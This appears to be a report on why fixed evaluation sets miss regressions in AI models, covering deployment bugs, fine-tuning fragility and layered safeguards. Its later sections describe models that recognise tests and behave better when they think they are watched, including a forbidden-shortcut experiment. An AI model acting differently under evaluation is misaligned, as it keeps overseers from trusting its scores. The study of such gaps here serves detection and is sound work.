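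The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In a 1,000-question test on the same servers, about eight questions would have gone to the wrong server. Even if the model had failed all eight because of the fault, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 points, which a test of that size can't reliably detect. The harm was concentrated on some users, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour.

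A test on separate servers would have missed the routing fault. Keeping the software and settings fixed makes the comparison between two versions fair, but it also prevents the test from detecting faults in the service that people use. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

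| Change | What happened in testing |
|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | Tests showed slightly worse results, and Anthropic accepted them |
| Clearing old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug made it happen at every later turn, but only in such sessions |
| An instruction to keep answers short | Weeks of tests showed no regression |

Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations on the instruction to keep answers short, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction. More tasks would have caught this loss earlier, but they would have caught the idle-session bug only if at least one test included an hour-long pause. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. The reduced reasoning was visible in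 the tests from the start, but Anthropic misjudged how much loss users would tolerate.

### Equal scores, unequal strength

Two models can also have the same score today and respond very differently to the next update. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained three copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Each copy was trained on 4,480 examples, counting repeats. The "drilled" copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" copy on 4,480 different solutions once each. The "fresh-solution" copy was trained on the drilled copy's problems just as often, but with a new solution each time.

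Sheikh then continued the training on material that doesn't teach mathematics, either a full pass through a set of everyday instructions or one of two short but harsher stress tests. The table shows accuracy on 221 competition problems when the model had to reason before answering.

| Model | Before further training | After everyday instructions | After instruction stress test | After stress test on puzzles with bare answers |
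|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

An anchor task would have shown no meaningful difference between the models before the further training. The drilled and fresh-solution copies were trained on the same problems equally often, so the drilled copy's weakness came from repeating the same texts, not from seeing few problems.

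A possible explanation lies in the adapter, the only part of the model that Sheikh trained. It adds the product of two small matrices, $BA$, to each large weight matrix it adapts. If a later update changes them by $\Delta B$ and $\Delta A$, the product changes by

$$(B+\Delta B)(A+\Delta A)-BA=\Delta B\,A+B\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,\Delta A .$$

The larger $A$ and $B$ are, the further the same small change to them moves the model's weights. Repetition had made them larger, and later updates moved the drilled model's weights 1.6 times as far as the once-trained model's. Sheikh did not test whether this caused the break.

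The finding depends on how the next team trains the model. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the model's weights and started a new one, training on everyday instructions did not harm the drilled model. After the instruction stress test, it still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained model, though this was a single run. When the stress test continued the existing adapter instead, the drilled model's extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across runs, and nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted its size. Most of the lost reasoning was still in the model, since five steps of reasoning training restored nearly all of it.

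Hidden fragility can lead a team to blame the wrong update. Someone who tested the drilled model before and after training it on the everyday instructions would see its score fall 9.4 points and suspect the instructions, although the same training did not harm the other two models. To check for fragility before a release, a team can briefly train copies of the baseline and the updated model on the same unrelated data and then run the anchor set on both. This requires an extra training run for each version, and mild training can miss a weakness that harsher training would expose.

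### Losing one of several safeguards

A loss can also stay hidden when something else compensates for it. Suppose a chat service has a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and a separate filter that blocks 99% of the harmful answers the model gives. One harmful request in 10,000 succeeds. If an update lowers the model's refusal rate to 90% and the filter works as well as before, one in 1,000 succeeds. Testing the whole service on 300 harmful prompts would show no failures 97% of the time before the update and 74% of the time after it. With the filter switched off, the same test would show about 3 failures before the update and 30 after.

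Testing each safeguard alone reveals losses that a test of the whole service misses. This is harder inside a model, where a tester can't switch off the reasons for a refusal one at a time. Varied attacks can partly substitute for this, because a disguised request may avoid triggering one of those reasons and show whether another still works.

The compiler fault at Anthropic shows how easily people can lose track of what a safeguard does. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the root cause, and removed the workaround, which had also been masking a deeper fault. That fault then produced completely wrong results for certain combinations of model and workload. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a test that included it could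 still have passed.

### When the model recognises the test

Safety scores are harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In Anthropic's audits, recognition seemed to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

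If recognition does improve behaviour, a steady score can hide a large decline. Let $r$ be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, and let $f_{\text{test}}$ and $f_{\text{use}}$ be its failure rates on prompts it takes for a test and for real use. The measured failure rate is

$$r f_{\text{test}}+(1-r)f_{\text{use}}.$$

Suppose the baseline recognises 40% of the test prompts as tests, and fails 1% of those and 5% of the others. The updated model recognises 90%, and fails 1% of those and 25% of the others. Both have a measured failure rate of 3.4%. If neither model mistakes real requests for tests, the failure rate in use has risen from 5% to 25%.

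A small experiment suggests that the effect can differ sharply between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Shortcuts without the line | Shortcuts with the line |
|---|---|---|
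| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model scores 46 points higher with the line and 23 points higher without it. These results are tentative and come from one artificial task, but they show why a team should keep the wording of such cues fixed. The team can also include both versions of the prompt in the anchor set and watch whether the gap between their scores grows.

A model's score on a safety test can depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if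 it was wrong. A safety score can therefore fall because an updated model guesses the purpose wrongly more often. Asking both versions of the model afterwards what they think the test was for would help to identify such cases, although their explanations may not be accurate.

### Looking beyond the fixed tests

Developers already combine anchor sets with other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers actively look for ways to make a model misbehave. Each falls short somewhere. The methods most useful for finding unexpected losses give up some of the control that makes anchor scores comparable:

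| Method | What it can catch | Why versions are harder to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of real use | Tasks and conditions missing from the tests | Users and their requests change |
| User reports | Unexpected failures that people notice | The number of reports also depends on publicity and patience |
| Newly written tests | Losses on new material that hasn't leaked | Earlier versions have no scores on them |
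| Open-ended probing | Behaviour that nobody thought to test | Testers ask different questions each time |
| Gradual release | Failures in the live service | Ratings and usage are indirect measures of quality |

With users' permission, a team can save real requests and give the same ones to both versions of the model, which makes the results from real use partly comparable. This works well for single questions. In a longer conversation, the user's second message was a reply to the old model's first answer and may make no sense after the new model's answer.

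User reports exposed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic says they enabled it to find the faults in Claude Code. But people report only what bothers them, so users who enjoy flattery have no reason to report it. Rare faults also produce few reports at first. If 0.8% of answers are bad and users report one bad answer in a thousand, 100,000 requests will produce fewer than one report on average.

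Gradual release can provide a fairer comparison than reports alone. If the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version, both versions receive the same kinds of requests in the same week. Random assignment isn't enough if the trial measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o showed. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first when it missed the faults of 2025. After the Claude Code complaints, it added a waiting period before wider release for any change that might make the model less capable. A longer trial gives slow or rare problems time to appear, and grading a sample of answers for honesty and accuracy can reveal harm that users' ratings miss.

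Newly written tests and open-ended probing are much more informative if the team has kept the baseline model. When a tester finds a failure in the updated model, the team can write several variants of the prompt and run them on both versions, since the original failure may have been due to chance. If the baseline does clearly better on the variants, the team has found a regression that its anchor set missed, and can add the variants to the set before the next update.
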